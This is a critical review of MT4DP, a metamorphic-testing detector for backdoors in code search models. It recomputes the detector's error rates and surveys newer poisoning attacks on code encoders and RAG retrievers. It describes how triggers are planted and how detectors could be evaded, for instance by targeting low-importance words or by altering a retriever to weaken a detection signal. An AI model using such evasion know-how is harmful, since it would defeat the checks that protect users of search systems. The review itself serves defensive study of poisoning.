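The 1,000 lists have 50,000 places in total, filled from only 1,719 snippets, so the average snippet appears in about 29 lists. Chen and colleagues don't say whether a trigger planted for one query also appears in the other lists that contain the same snippet. If it does, the results for a "file" query could include several snippets with the trigger, and together they could affect the query's score more than a single snippet can.

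The attacks were strongest on the recurrent network, where the average normalised rank was 18.38%, compared with 31.73% on CodeT5 and 36.35% on CodeBERT. A lower rank means a stronger attack.

### Results by model

These are MT4DP's F1 scores in the 24 tests, in per cent.

| Attack | Target word | Recurrent network | CodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed inert code | file | 46.9 | 28.6 | 19.1 |
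| Fixed inert code | data | 48.7 | 24.2 | 17.9 |
| Varied inert code | file | 49.6 | 32.7 | 17.4 |
| Varied inert code | data | 46.0 | 17.7 | 18.6 |
| Renamed identifiers | file | 35.8 | 32.6 | 23.3 |
| Renamed identifiers | data | 12.6 | 25.9 | 29.5 |
| Constant unfolding | file | 34.1 | 32.7 | 23.5 |
| Constant unfolding | data | 40.7 | 24.1 | 21.8 |
| Average | | 39.3 | 27.3 | 21.4 |

With only three types of model, it is hard to say how much the strength of an attack affects detection. A strong backdoor should be easier to detect, and MT4DP did score best on the recurrent network. But it did worse on CodeT5 than on CodeBERT, even though the attacks were also somewhat stronger on CodeT5.

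The lowest score, 12.6%, is for renamed identifiers on the recurrent network with "data" as the target. Chen and colleagues report only the average strength of the attacks for each type of model, so it's unclear whether this attack worked. If it didn't, MT4DP had little to detect.

An F1 score doesn't show how many queries a detector gets right. Chen and colleagues give precision and accuracy rather than counts, but the counts follow from those two figures. For fixed inert code on CodeBERT with "file" as the target, precision was 19.13% and accuracy was 71.6%. If t is the number of poisoned queries found and f is the number of false alarms, then:

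t / (t + f) = 0.1913

(t + 900 − f) / 1,000 = 0.716

The second equation means that f is 184 more than t. Putting that into the first gives t = 57 and f = 241.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned queries | 57 | 43 | 100 |
| Clean queries | 241 | 659 | 900 |
| Total | 298 | 702 | 1,000 |

About four in five of MT4DP's warnings were wrong, and it missed 43 of the 100 poisoned queries. These counts give the published F1 score of 28.64%.

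The same method works for the other 23 tests, apart from two apparent misprints for CodeT5. A precision of 16.80% should be 11.68%, and an accuracy of 65.80% should be 68.50%. With these corrections, all the scores are consistent.

### A rule that flags every query

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) recommends comparing any new detector with simple methods. The simplest are to flag every query or none. Chen and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it can be made from their published scores and the 10% base rate.

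| Rule | Poisoned queries found, of 100 | False alarms, of 900 | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT4DP on the recurrent network | 64 | 160 | 28.32% | 39.28% | 80.45% |
| MT4DP on CodeBERT | 46 | 195 | 19.45% | 27.32% | 75.18% |
| MT4DP on CodeT5 | 42 | 247 | 14.41% | 21.41% | 69.46% |
| Flag every query | 100 | 900 | 10% | 18.18% | 10% |
| Flag no queries | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0% | 90% |

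The MT4DP rows are averages over eight tests. Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, object to averaging F1 scores in this way because F1 is a ratio. Summing the counts before calculating F1 makes little difference here, giving 39.7%, 27.2% and 21.4%.

Flagging every query may look like an odd standard, but it is the best F1 that a detector can expect without any information about the queries. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved this in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. Suppose a detector picks c of the 1,000 queries at random. On average a tenth of them will be poisoned, so its F1 will be about:

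0.2c / (100 + c)

This rises with c. It is 14.3% for 250 queries and 18.2% for all 1,000.

MT4DP's F1 was above 18.2%, the score from flagging everything, in 20 of the 24 tests. Its average F1 was more than twice that score on the recurrent network, about 50% higher on CodeBERT and 18% higher on CodeT5.

A detector can have an F1 below 18.2% and still do better than chance. With varied inert code on CodeBERT and "data" as the target, MT4DP's F1 was only 17.7%, but it flagged slightly more of the poisoned queries (32%) than of the clean ones (25.4%). Precision is a better check of whether a detector beats chance, because random flagging would give a precision of about 10%. MT4DP's precision was higher than that in 23 of the 24 tests. The exception was again renamed identifiers on the recurrent network with "data" as the target, where it flagged 19% of the poisoned queries and 20.3% of the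 clean ones.

Accuracy favours the opposite rule, and MT4DP never scored above 83.1%. Chen and colleagues give accuracy less weight for this reason.

MT4DP detects a real difference between poisoned and clean queries, but it would be hard to use on individual searches. If a search service based on CodeBERT blocked every flagged query, it would stop fewer than half of the poisoned searches and would also block more than a fifth of the clean ones.

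The 10% base rate is reasonable for a model known to be poisoned, since "file" and "data" make up 11.6% and 9.3% of the occurrences of the ten suspect words in the dataset. But a company running the test doesn't know whether its model is poisoned. If only one model in ten is, and clean models produce false alarms at the same rate as poisoned ones, then 1% of the queries tested across all models are poisoned. MT4DP's average precision on CodeBERT would then fall to about 2%. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (Williams, 2020) studies this relationship between precision and base rate.

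### Two replacements and one weight

Chen and colleagues repeated the eight CodeBERT tests with only the mask or only the synonym to see what each adds. The average F1 was 15.5% with the mask, 16.7% with the synonym and 27.3% with both.

They conclude that each replacement is effective, because each beat the older detectors. But in 13 of these 16 tests, the F1 was below the 18.2% that results from flagging every query, and the averages are not far above the 14.3% that results from flagging a quarter of the queries at random.

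This is a weak result for the idea behind MT4DP. Either replacement removes the target word, so either one should switch off the backdoor and expose it. They probably don't because changing a word also reorders ordinary results, and one comparison can't separate that reordering from the backdoor's effect.

Combining the two replacements could help if a poor synonym and a poor mask tend to disturb different snippets, since MT4DP counts only snippets that move both times. Even so, some of the gains are surprisingly large. For varied inert code with "file" as the target, the F1 was 11.7% with the mask and 13.3% with the synonym, but 32.7% with both. Chen and colleagues don't give precision or recall for the single replacements, so it is unclear whether the gain came from fewer false alarms or from finding more poisoned queries.

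Chen and colleagues chose the weight of 0.7 for changes in rank using the same three attacks for which they then reported results. Arp and colleagues call this biased parameter selection and recommend choosing settings on separate data. The effect is probably small, because there is only one weight to adjust. Chen and colleagues could have checked by choosing the weight on the models that targeted "file" and testing it on those that targeted "data".

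### The comparison with older detectors

Chen and colleagues compared MT4DP with activation clustering, spectral signatures and ONION, which all look for poisoned code and ignore the query. Of these three, ONION did best, with an average F1 of 9.39% on CodeBERT. MT4DP scored 27.32%, which is 191% higher.

None of the three reached an F1 of 18.2% in any test. The highest was ONION's 12.98%, for constant unfolding with "data" as the target. MT4DP scored almost three times as high as ONION, but ONION scored only about half of what flagging everything would achieve.

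Average precision rose by 265%, from 5.32% to 19.45%. Accuracy rose by 35%, from 55.86% to 75.18%. Chen and colleagues mistakenly report the rise in accuracy as 135%, but the final accuracy was 1.35 times the original.

The detectors also performed different tasks, since MT4DP classified queries as poisoned or clean and the others classified snippets. Only 100 of the 1,719 snippets (5.8%) contained a trigger, so the researchers added triggers to another 72 to raise the share to 10%. This made the base rates equal, but one task may still be easier than the other.

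The comparison would have been fairer if every detector had judged the same thing. For example, the researchers could have counted a query as flagged if ONION flagged any of its 50 results. ONION's accuracy suggests that it flagged a large share of the snippets, so nearly every query would have been flagged. Its F1 would then have been close to 18.2%, about twice the score it received for judging snippets.

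Some of the published scores for the older detectors are impossible if 10% of the samples are poisoned. On the recurrent network, spectral signatures had an accuracy of 90.5% to 91.0% in all eight tests, with a precision of 3% to 5%. Flagging nothing would give an accuracy of 90%, and a detector can exceed that only if it makes more correct flags than false ones, which means a precision above 50%.

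One possible explanation is that some of these scores come from a set with fewer poisoned snippets. In the original set, where 5.8% of snippets were poisoned, flagging everything would give an F1 of 11.0%, and ONION scored slightly higher than that in two of its eight tests. The problem doesn't affect MT4DP's own scores, which are consistent with 10% of snippets being poisoned.

ONION seems to perform poorly outside this experiment too. Sun and colleagues tested it on code search for KillBadCode. At a base rate of 10%, the recall and false-positive rate they measured would give an F1 of 10.0%, close to the 9.39% that Chen and colleagues found.

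KillBadCode itself would have been a harder detector to beat. In those tests it had full recall and an average false-positive rate of 6.12%, which would give an F1 of about 78% at the same base rate. Sun and colleagues published it in February 2025, five months before MT4DP, but Chen and colleagues don't mention it.

KillBadCode cleans training data, so it isn't a direct substitute for a test of a finished model. But Chen and colleagues call MT4DP the new state of the art, and their experiments support that claim only against three weak detectors.

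They also left out CodeDetector, which looks for tokens that strongly affect a model's predictions, because its developers hadn't released the code. Sun and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description and got poor results, but kept those results out of their paper because the developers hadn't confirmed that the rebuilt version was correct.

### Counting flags by word

MT4DP is more convincing as a way to find the target word than as a way to judge single queries. Chen and colleagues published the number of flags per 100 queries for each word in one test, which used renamed identifiers on CodeBERT and "file" as the target.

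| Word | Queries flagged |
|---|---|
| file | 63 |
| string | 37 |
| object | 35 |
| function | 31 |
| list | 29 |
| return | 22 |
| data | 21 |
| value | 14 |
| param | 4 |
| given | 1 |

MT4DP flagged 257 queries, but only 63 were poisoned, so about three in four warnings were wrong. Even so, "file" was clearly ahead of the other words.

Counting flagged queries for each word works because chance errors matter less in larger samples. If MT4DP had a 63% chance of flagging each "file" query and a 37% chance of flagging each "string" query, then with ten queries for each word, it would flag at least as many "string" queries as "file" queries about one time in six. With 100 queries for each, this would happen about once in 10,000.

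A larger sample doesn't remove differences between the words themselves. If the nine clean words were all equally likely to be flagged, most of their counts would fall between 13 and 30, but five are outside that range. These five include "given", which adds little to a query's meaning, and "string" and "object", which often name the kind of thing the code handles.

A weakly poisoned word could therefore rank below a clean word that matters more to the search. In one test, which used renamed identifiers on the recurrent network with "data" as the target, MT4DP flagged "data" 19 times and the other nine words an average of 20.3 times, so at least one clean word must have ranked above it.

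Chen and colleagues don't give counts by word for the other tests, but the totals allow a rough estimate. In the table above, "string", the highest clean word, has 1.7 times the average for the clean words. If that ratio held in every test, the real target would have come first in seven of the eight tests on CodeBERT, seven of eight on the recurrent network and only one of eight on CodeT5.

The table also doesn't match the main results. The precision and accuracy published there for the same attack, model and target word imply that MT4DP flagged 219 queries, of which 52 were poisoned, while the table gives 257 and 63. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have used a different sample of queries or retrained the model.

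The scores could vary quite a lot from one attempt to the next, and the paper gives no measure of this. The researchers ran each detector ten times and averaged the results, but MT4DP has no random step once the model, queries and synonyms are fixed. Its average counts are whole numbers in all 24 tests, as they would be if all ten runs were identical. Training several models on the same poisoned data, or drawing new sets of 100 queries, would give a better idea of the variation.

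### Is it the backdoor or the word?

All 100 poisoned queries in each test contain the same word. MT4DP may flag them because of the backdoor, or because replacing that word changes the results a lot in any model, poisoned or not. The main scores can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Arp and colleagues describe a similar problem in network security. If most of the attacks in a dataset come from one part of the internet, a detector may learn to recognise those addresses instead of the attacks. They call this a spurious correlation and found it in 20% of the 30 security papers they examined. Every paper had at least three of the ten kinds of flaw they looked for.

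Such flaws remain common. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on large language models and security and found at least one of nine flaws in each. Only 15.7% of the flaws they found were acknowledged in the papers. Chen and colleagues discuss only three limits of their experiments: the choice of models, the use of a single programming language and the missing comparison with CodeDetector.

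The results include a partial check on whether MT4DP detects the backdoor or just words that are important to the query. With renamed identifiers on CodeBERT, it flagged "data" 21 times when "file" was the target and 42 times when "data" was the target. Because the word is the same in both cases, its importance to the query can't easily explain the doubling, and the backdoor is the more likely reason. But the two models were trained separately and have different thresholds, which may explain some of the change.

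Chen and colleagues don't report how often "file" was flagged in the model that targeted "data", so the same check for "file" can only be a rough estimate. In that model, MT4DP raised 182 false alarms on nine words, including "file". In the table of flags by word, the eight words other than "file" and "data" account for 173. If those eight had the same total in both models, "file" would have only nine flags when it wasn't the target, compared with 63 when it was.

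That guess depends on counts staying the same between models, but the counts in the two sets of results for "file" differ even though the attack is the same. Still, the guess suggests that the backdoor causes many of the flags.

A few more runs would settle the question. The table shows what it would mean if MT4DP flagged far fewer than 63 of the "file" queries in each run.

| Run | What a large fall in flags would show | Extra work |
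|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned model, with no triggers in the search results | MT4DP reacts to the trigger in the code | Scoring the lists collected before the researchers planted the triggers |
| The models that targeted "data" | Poisoning aimed at "file" causes the flags, and the word alone doesn't | Counting existing results by word |
| A clean model with the same ten words | The same, with no other backdoor to confuse the result | Testing one clean model |

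The run without triggers is especially useful because one planted snippet has little influence on a query's score. If the number of flags stayed the same without triggers, MT4DP would be reacting to a general shift in the results, and comparison with the clean model would show whether poisoning had caused that shift.

The researchers could also make "given" or "param" the target. When these words were clean, MT4DP flagged "given" only once and "param" only four times. If poisoning raised either count to 40 or 50, the word's importance could hardly explain the increase. If the count stayed low, an attacker could avoid detection by choosing a target word that adds little to a query's meaning, as long as the backdoor still worked.

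Nobody seems to have published any of these runs. Chen and colleagues posted their paper as a preprint on 15 July 2025, and it appears to have no later version or independent replication.

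## 2025 to 2026: clean models that also break the relation

Chen and colleagues never ran the finished MT4DP on a clean model, so its false-alarm rate on clean models is unknown. The best available evidence comes from researchers who reworded inputs to other clean models and measured how much the outputs changed.

### Synonyms and paraphrases in text search

Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues tested eight dense retrievers in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026). These models rank text passages by vector similarity, much as a code search model with two encoders ranks code. Six were built on large language models with four to eight billion parameters, and the other two were smaller models of an older type.

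Li and colleagues took queries from MS MARCO (web searches), Natural Questions and HotpotQA (questions answered from Wikipedia), and FiQA (questions about finance). They altered the queries by misspelling a word, swapping two words, replacing a word with a synonym, paraphrasing the whole query, or removing minor words such as "the". They measured the effect with nDCG@10, a score that is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top of the first ten results.

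On MS MARCO, replacing one word with a synonym lowered the score by 22% to 27%, and paraphrasing lowered it by 13% to 20%. On HotpotQA, paraphrasing lowered it by only about 3%. Li and colleagues think query length may partly explain the difference. HotpotQA queries average 17.6 words and MS MARCO queries average 6.0, so changing one word affects a larger share of an MS MARCO query. None of the four collections contains code, but the code search query "Get file from data dump" has five words, which suggests that MS MARCO is the closest guide to code search.

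Newer models handled misspellings better than older ones, but the gap was much narrower for synonyms. On MS MARCO, a misspelling lowered the scores of the three general-purpose language-model retrievers by 6% to 12%, compared with about 42% for Contriever, one of the older models.

Poor synonyms caused some of the loss. The software turned "when did the apple iphone se come out" into "when did the apple iphone se arriving out". MT4DP picks its synonyms by vector similarity, which should disturb a clean model less.

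These percentages are average falls in score, not false-positive rates. Suppose every query has one relevant passage, which ranks first. The query's score falls from 1 to 0.63 if the passage drops to second place, and to 0 if it leaves the top ten. An average fall of 25% could mean that the passage left the top ten for a quarter of the queries, or that it dropped to second place for about two-thirds of them. The score also ignores changes in the order of irrelevant results, which MT4DP counts.

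Rewording can also break the relation by improving the results. In *Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature* (2026), a conversational style lowered a dense retriever's nDCG@10 from 0.780 to 0.690, while a keyword-heavy style raised it to 0.804.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) covers systems in which a language model answers questions from retrieved documents. Paraphrasing a question often changed the retrieved documents entirely, but average answer accuracy stayed about the same. A ranking can therefore change a great deal without harming the user.

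### When the follow-up asks for something else

A violation means little if the follow-up query has a different meaning. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) measured how often this happens in language tasks rather than search. They used their tool, LLMORPH, to run about 561,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The tests used 36 metamorphic relations and covered tasks such as answering questions and judging whether a review is positive.

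The models broke the relations in 18% of tests. The rate was 19% when the tool replaced words with synonyms and 17% when it paraphrased the text.

Cho and colleagues checked 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a follow-up input that changed the meaning too much or, where the relation called for a different answer, too little. For example, the tool misspelled "capital" in a question about the capital of Chile as "apitpul", which a reader might not recognise. Even a good synonym can be wrong for the task, since changing "great" to "superb" in a film review may properly raise its score.

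Someone looking for poisoning would also have to count most of the real faults as false alarms, because an ordinary model can be faulty and contradict itself without having been attacked. For that purpose, the 18% is a better guide than the 38% of warnings that were wrong.

Repeating a test doesn't remove these errors. Cho and colleagues ran every failed test nine more times because a language model's answers vary from run to run. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 46% of those caused by a bad follow-up input recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of those caused by real faults. The bad input is the same in every run, so it keeps producing the same mismatch. A code search model normally returns the same ranking for the same query, so only a different follow-up query can provide new evidence.

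### Backdoors that nobody planted

A model trained on clean data can also learn to respond to some pattern in code much as a poisoned model responds to a trigger. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, call this a natural backdoor. Some of them had also worked on BADCODE and KillBadCode.

They trained CodeBERT, CodeT5 and a similar model called UniXcoder on the clean Python functions in CodeSearchNet. Then they searched for natural triggers with a method called trigger inversion, which works backwards from the behaviour an attacker would want. They chose a target word, "file" or "data", and took a sample of queries that contained it. They inserted a string of name fragments into a function or variable name in each code snippet and calculated the average of:

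(1 − s)²

Here, s is the model's matching score for a query and the altered snippet. The average approaches 0 as the model's scores for all snippets approach a perfect match. The method uses the model's gradients to choose which fragments to replace, keeps the changes that lower the average, and repeats.

The natural triggers gave an average normalised rank of 23.6% on CodeBERT, 24.6% on CodeT5 and 26.5% on UniXcoder when the target word was "file", and 30.9%, 31.6% and 26.6% when it was "data". Wan and colleagues' planted logging loop reached 29.1% for "file" on CodeBERT, so a natural trigger can be about as strong as a weak planted one. Chen, Sun and colleagues found that BADCODE's planted triggers were stronger than the natural ones.

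The paper describes the snippets' starting positions only as the upper 50% of the list. If the snippets had been spread evenly over the top half, their average position would have been 25% even without a trigger. They more likely started near the middle, as in the earlier attacks, because the most effective defence returned them to between 47% and 50%.

Each trigger that Chen, Sun and colleagues examined contained at least one token that was unusually common in training examples with the target word. This is some evidence that the triggers are backdoors, and not just the few high-scoring names that a large enough search would find in almost any model. In `align_FN_loads_sam_filename`, the token was `filename`, whose association with "file" was 6.5 standard deviations above the average for all tokens. Removing it weakened the attack, raising the average rank from 31.0% to 40.9%, while removing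 other tokens generally made little difference. The association doesn't explain everything, since the most biased tokens worked only slightly better than random ones when used without the rest of a trigger.

For the query "Read credentials from file", for example, CodeBERT gave sixth place to a snippet with a hard-coded secret key. Renaming a variable in the snippet from `path` to `filename` moved the snippet up to second. The name `filename` occurs in 3.66% of the Python functions in the dataset, so a programmer could easily cause the same effect by accident.

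### How the defences fared

The table shows the average normalised rank of snippets with natural triggers, averaged over "file" and "data". A higher rank means a better defence.

| Defence | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 28.1% | 26.5% |
| Activation clustering | 34.3% | 30.8% | 32.2% |
| KillBadCode | 33.6% | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| DeCE | 35.7% | 32.8% | 35.4% |
| CodePurify | 37.1% | 33.0% | 38.2% |
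| Unlearning | 49.3% | 46.9% | 49.9% |

DeCE changes the training objective to stop the model from relying too heavily on triggers. CodePurify finds and replaces suspicious tokens in the code. Both helped a little, as did the two methods that filter the training data. Some of the improvement from filtering may come from retraining itself, because the researchers had fitted the triggers to the original model.

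KillBadCode worked very well against planted triggers, whose tokens look out of place. But a name such as `filename` looks normal, and the functions that contain it are genuine.

Unlearning trains the model further on examples that contain a known trigger, until the trigger stops working. It lowered the mean reciprocal rank for ordinary searches by 2.5 to 4.6 percentage points. It had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers tested it on triggers found by the same method that supplied its training examples. They acknowledge that it does not protect against triggers the search has missed. A second search method they developed found more varied triggers, so a model probably has many of them.

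### Why a clean model can fail the test

Chen, Sun and colleagues did not test MT4DP, but natural backdoors should also break its relation. Suppose a clean model has learned to associate "file" in a query with `filename` in code, so it gives functions that contain `filename` a higher score when the query includes "file". Replacing "file" with "document" reduces that advantage, so these functions fall in the ranking and others rise. MT4DP measures only this change in ranking, and a planted backdoor produces the same kind of change.

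Associations of this kind seem to be common. *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark for searching C and C++ code, compares results before and after replacing the names in the code with neutral or random ones. Models did far worse without meaningful names, even though the code did the same thing. Further training improved some models' overall scores but did not close the gap.

Many of these associations are useful. A function with a variable called `filename` probably handles a file, and a developer who searches for "file" may want to see it. Chen, Sun and colleagues accept that the boundary between a legitimate clue and a natural backdoor isn't always clear. They call a feature a natural backdoor when a model relies on it much more than the rest of the code justifies.

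A warning about a clean model is therefore false if the company wants to know whether someone poisoned the training data, but it may be correct if the company wants to know whether someone could manipulate the results. An attacker who finds a natural trigger doesn't need to touch the training data, and can publish vulnerable code with the right variable name where the search engine will index it.

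Removing poisoned examples and retraining can eliminate a planted backdoor, but a natural backdoor will probably return because it comes from genuine examples. A company that mistakes a natural backdoor for a planted one could also spend a long time looking for a nonexistent attacker.

A violation doesn't prove that a natural backdoor exists either, since replacing an important word can legitimately change a ranking. The tester could check by keeping the query the same and renaming variables in the top results, which doesn't change what the code does. A large fall in rank would show that the model depends heavily on names. It wouldn't show whether an attacker caused this dependence, because BADCODE also hides its triggers in names.

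### Fifty-seven true warnings among 2,730

False alarms matter most when attacks are rare. In one of Chen and colleagues' CodeBERT tests, MT4DP had a recall of 57% and a false-positive rate of 27%. If 1% of 10,000 queries activated a backdoor, MT4DP would, at those rates, catch 57 of the 100 affected queries and wrongly flag 2,673 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 2% of its warnings would be correct.

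The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.6% for half of the warnings to be true at the same recall. That would be very hard for a synonym-based test to achieve, because a single synonym can lower a good retriever's score by a quarter.

### Several follow-up queries

One remedy is to test each query several times, with a new synonym and a new altered version each time, and to act only if every test fails. The table assumes that each test has the error rates above and that the results are independent.

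| Tests that must all fail | Affected queries caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 2,673 | 2.1% |
| 2 | 32 | 722 | 4.3% |
| 3 | 19 | 195 | 8.7% |
| 4 | 11 | 53 | 16.7% |

If the results were independent, four tests would remove 98% of the false alarms but miss almost nine in ten of the affected queries. They probably wouldn't be independent. If a backdoor that fails one test fails them all, recall would stay at 57% and about half of the warnings would be true. But if clean queries fail because "file" matters to their meaning, every replacement will disturb them and extra tests will remove few false alarms, so adding synonyms helps mainly when the original synonym was a bad one.

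This remedy needs no labels. It mainly requires computation, but not much for a model with separate encoders. Good synonyms are harder to obtain. A tester could use a language model to reject follow-ups that change the meaning, but would then have to trust that model, and would need judged examples to measure its accuracy.

### A threshold for each word

MT4DP often wrongly flags some words, such as "string", and rarely flags others, such as "given". A separate threshold for each suspect word would account for this difference.

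MT4DP would lose the evidence of poisoning if it used the average score of each word's own queries, which is the obvious way to avoid labels. It would then compare poisoned queries only with each other and flag roughly half of the queries for every word, whether or not that word was the target.

The threshold for "file" should reflect how much its queries would move without a backdoor. The tester could estimate this from other words that are about as common and as specific, but nine clean words are too few to do so reliably. Adjusting for query length is easier. Li and colleagues' results suggest that short queries move more, so the tester could compare each query only with others of similar length. This requires no labels and would remove one source of false alarms, but it would not account for differences between words.

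### A trusted reference model

A clean model would provide the missing thresholds directly. If each word's threshold were set for a false-positive rate of 1%, and the suspect model handled clean queries as the clean model does, the 10,000 queries in the example would produce 99 false alarms instead of 2,673. Even if recall stayed at 57%, only 37% of the warnings would be true, and a stricter threshold would probably lower recall.

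The reference model also has to resemble the suspect model. Li and colleagues compared three sizes of the same retriever, Qwen3, and found that larger ones were generally more robust to synonyms. A threshold based on a large reference model could therefore be too low for a small suspect model.

The average similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen documents may help in choosing a reference. Across seven retrievers on MS MARCO, it correlated at 0.97 with the loss caused by synonyms. A tester can calculate it without labels and look for a reference with a similar value. It is only a rough guide, because when Li and colleagues trained a small model to spread its vectors out, the model did not become consistently more stable.

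The best reference model would be one of the same type as the suspect model, trained on similar data. Chen, Sun and colleagues found that natural triggers often transfer between models trained on the same dataset, though they usually become weaker. The reference would therefore share many of the suspect model's natural backdoors, and comparing the two would tend to cancel these out and leave the planted ones. But if both datasets came from the same GitHub projects, the reference might also share the planted backdoor, and the comparison would hide it.

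Someone therefore has to establish that the reference model's training data is clean, so the test is no longer label-free. A company could first filter that data with KillBadCode, but this requires about 2,000 functions known to be clean. If the company has those functions and the suspect model's training data, it can search the suspect model's data for triggers directly.

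## 2025 to 2026: poisoning that the relation has not been tested on

Chen and colleagues tested MT4DP on four similar attacks, which plant a backdoor by poisoning the comments and functions a developer uses to train the model. Newer attacks poison the model at an earlier stage, use less conspicuous triggers, or leave the model alone and plant documents for it to retrieve. Nobody seems to have tested MT4DP on any of these, so the predictions below about what a query-rewording test would detect are inferred from how the relation works.

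### Encoders poisoned before fine-tuning

Developers often start from a pre-trained encoder such as CodeBERT and fine-tune it, training it further on examples of their own task. *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!*, a 2026 paper, describes an attacker who poisons an encoder and publishes it. A developer who fine-tunes that encoder on clean data still gets a backdoored model. In tests on three pre-trained models and three software engineering tasks, the attack's average success rate was 91.62%, while ordinary performance fell by only 1.26%. The abstract doesn't name the tasks, so it is unclear whether they included code search.

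KillBadCode wouldn't find this trigger by scanning the fine-tuning data, because the data doesn't contain it. MT4DP tests the finished model, so in principle it could detect a backdoor from either stage of training. If the encoder has learned to connect "file" with a trigger, and that connection survives fine-tuning, replacing "file" should disturb the ranking as usual.

But an encoder's backdoor may work without a target word. Suppose the trigger moves a snippet's vector close to the vectors of many common requests. The snippet would then rank high for both "build a file path" and "build a document path", so the two rankings would agree and the query would pass.

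A poisoned encoder could also defeat the comparison with a trusted reference model. If a company fine-tunes the suspect model and the reference from the same downloaded encoder, both inherit the backdoor and behave alike, even if all the fine-tuning data is clean.

### Triggers made from coding style

Programmers can write the same instruction in several ways, such as `i++` and `i = i + 1`, which both add one to a counter. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses rare ways of writing common instructions as triggers. The altered program does the same thing as before, and the attack adds no inert code.

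With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack on CodeBERT succeeded 93.2% to 99.7% of the time, depending on the task. It was also harder to detect than older attacks. On CodeT5, four detectors, including spectral signatures and activation clustering, found an average of 18.4% of the poisoned examples, compared with averages of 52.1% to 66.3% for three attacks that used inert code or altered names.

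Ye and colleagues tested five tasks (finding defects, finding duplicate code, and translating, repairing and summarising code), but not code search. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) also uses triggers that preserve the code's meaning, but on classification and code repair. In *Poison with Style*, the developer's own coding style is the trigger that makes a language model generate vulnerable code.

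These tasks have no search query, so their backdoors have no target word. To use a style trigger in code search, an attacker could pair it with a word such as "file". Replacing "file" should then switch off the backdoor, however the trigger is written. The results for constant unfolding, which also rewrites existing code, give this some support. On CodeBERT, MT4DP's average F1 was 28.4% for constant unfolding and 26.4% for fixed inert code. Neither score is high, but the less conspicuous trigger was no harder to detect.

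MT4DP would probably have more trouble identifying the trigger afterwards, because it looks for repeated names or sequences of code. An unusual loop may contain different variables and conditions in every function, so the functions share a structure but no particular text.

### Backdoors in text retrievers

Many systems built on language models answer questions from passages that a text retriever has found. Companies can download these retrievers too. *DisarmRAG* (2025) points out that an attacker could publish a poisoned retriever and promote it to developers. The Safetensors file format protects against hidden programs but not against changes to the model's weights.

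Grammar errors can serve as the trigger instead of a particular word. Long, Deng and colleagues (*Whispers in Grammars*, 2024) put grammar errors into some of the training questions and into the passages that answered them. Each question kept its correct passage, but the retriever learned to match faulty questions with faulty passages. The attacker then adds passages with grammar errors to the collection. In one example, the question "How tall is the actors who plays Hagrid during Harry Potter?" brings up an advertisement for a skirt. The planted passages made up only 0.048% of the collection, but in a collection of 21 million that is about 10,000 passages.

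A synonym test would probably miss this backdoor. Replacing "actors" with "performers" leaves the grammar error in place, so the retriever would return the attacker's passages for both questions. A better follow-up query would correct the grammar, although a clean retriever's results may also change with the correction, as they do with misspellings.

Replacing a word with a poorly fitting synonym could accidentally expose the backdoor. In a poisoned retriever, an ungrammatical follow-up query such as Li and colleagues' "when did the apple iphone se arriving out" could retrieve the attacker's passages even though the original query didn't. The test would flag a harmless question, but it would correctly detect a problem with the model.

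Other attacks don't need to add any passages. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, assume that a company downloads a poisoned retriever and uses it to search a trustworthy collection, Wikipedia. The trigger in most of their tests is the word "author". In one attack, the trigger makes the retriever return irrelevant passages instead of useful ones. On questions from HotpotQA, with the retriever E5, this lowered the F1 of the system's answers, a measure of how closely their wording matches the correct answers, from 54.0% to 25.6%. In another attack, the trigger makes the retriever return the article on Pavia Cathedral. For at least 99.8% of the questions with the trigger, the article was in the top three results every time the system searched.

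Replacing "author" with "writer" should keep both backdoors from triggering, but MT4DP's procedure might not measure the full effect of the first. It re-ranks only the source query's top 50, so it would miss any useful passages that the backdoor had pushed out of the top 50. A tester would need to run a full search for both the source query and the reworded one, then compare the results.

The tester would also have to reword the user's original question. In these experiments, a language model writes new search queries as it works, and the system adds the original question to each one, so rewording only the new query would leave "author" in the search.

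No one seems to have published a metamorphic test designed for poisoned text retrievers, but one of the detectors that Xu and colleagues tried comes close. It inserts a nearly meaningless word, such as "please" or "briefly", into the question and compares the top three documents before and after. It does this with eight different words and averages the change:

a(x) = (1/8) Σₖ [1 − J(S(x), S(xₖ))]

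Here S(x) is the set of documents found for question x, xₖ is x with the kth word added, and J is the Jaccard coefficient. If adding a word replaces one of the three documents, the two sets share two of their four distinct documents, so the word contributes 0.5 to the sum.

This test leaves "author" in both questions, so the backdoor stays active. It can work only if results under the backdoor are unusually stable or unusually unstable. Xu and colleagues measured how far the AUROC was from 50%, or chance level, on 1,000 questions, 30 of which contained "author". The average distance was 44.6 percentage points for the attack that hid useful passages and 34.0 for the cathedral attack. They also showed that an attacker can weaken this signal by modifying the retriever, which reduced the distances to 14.7 and 29.3 points.

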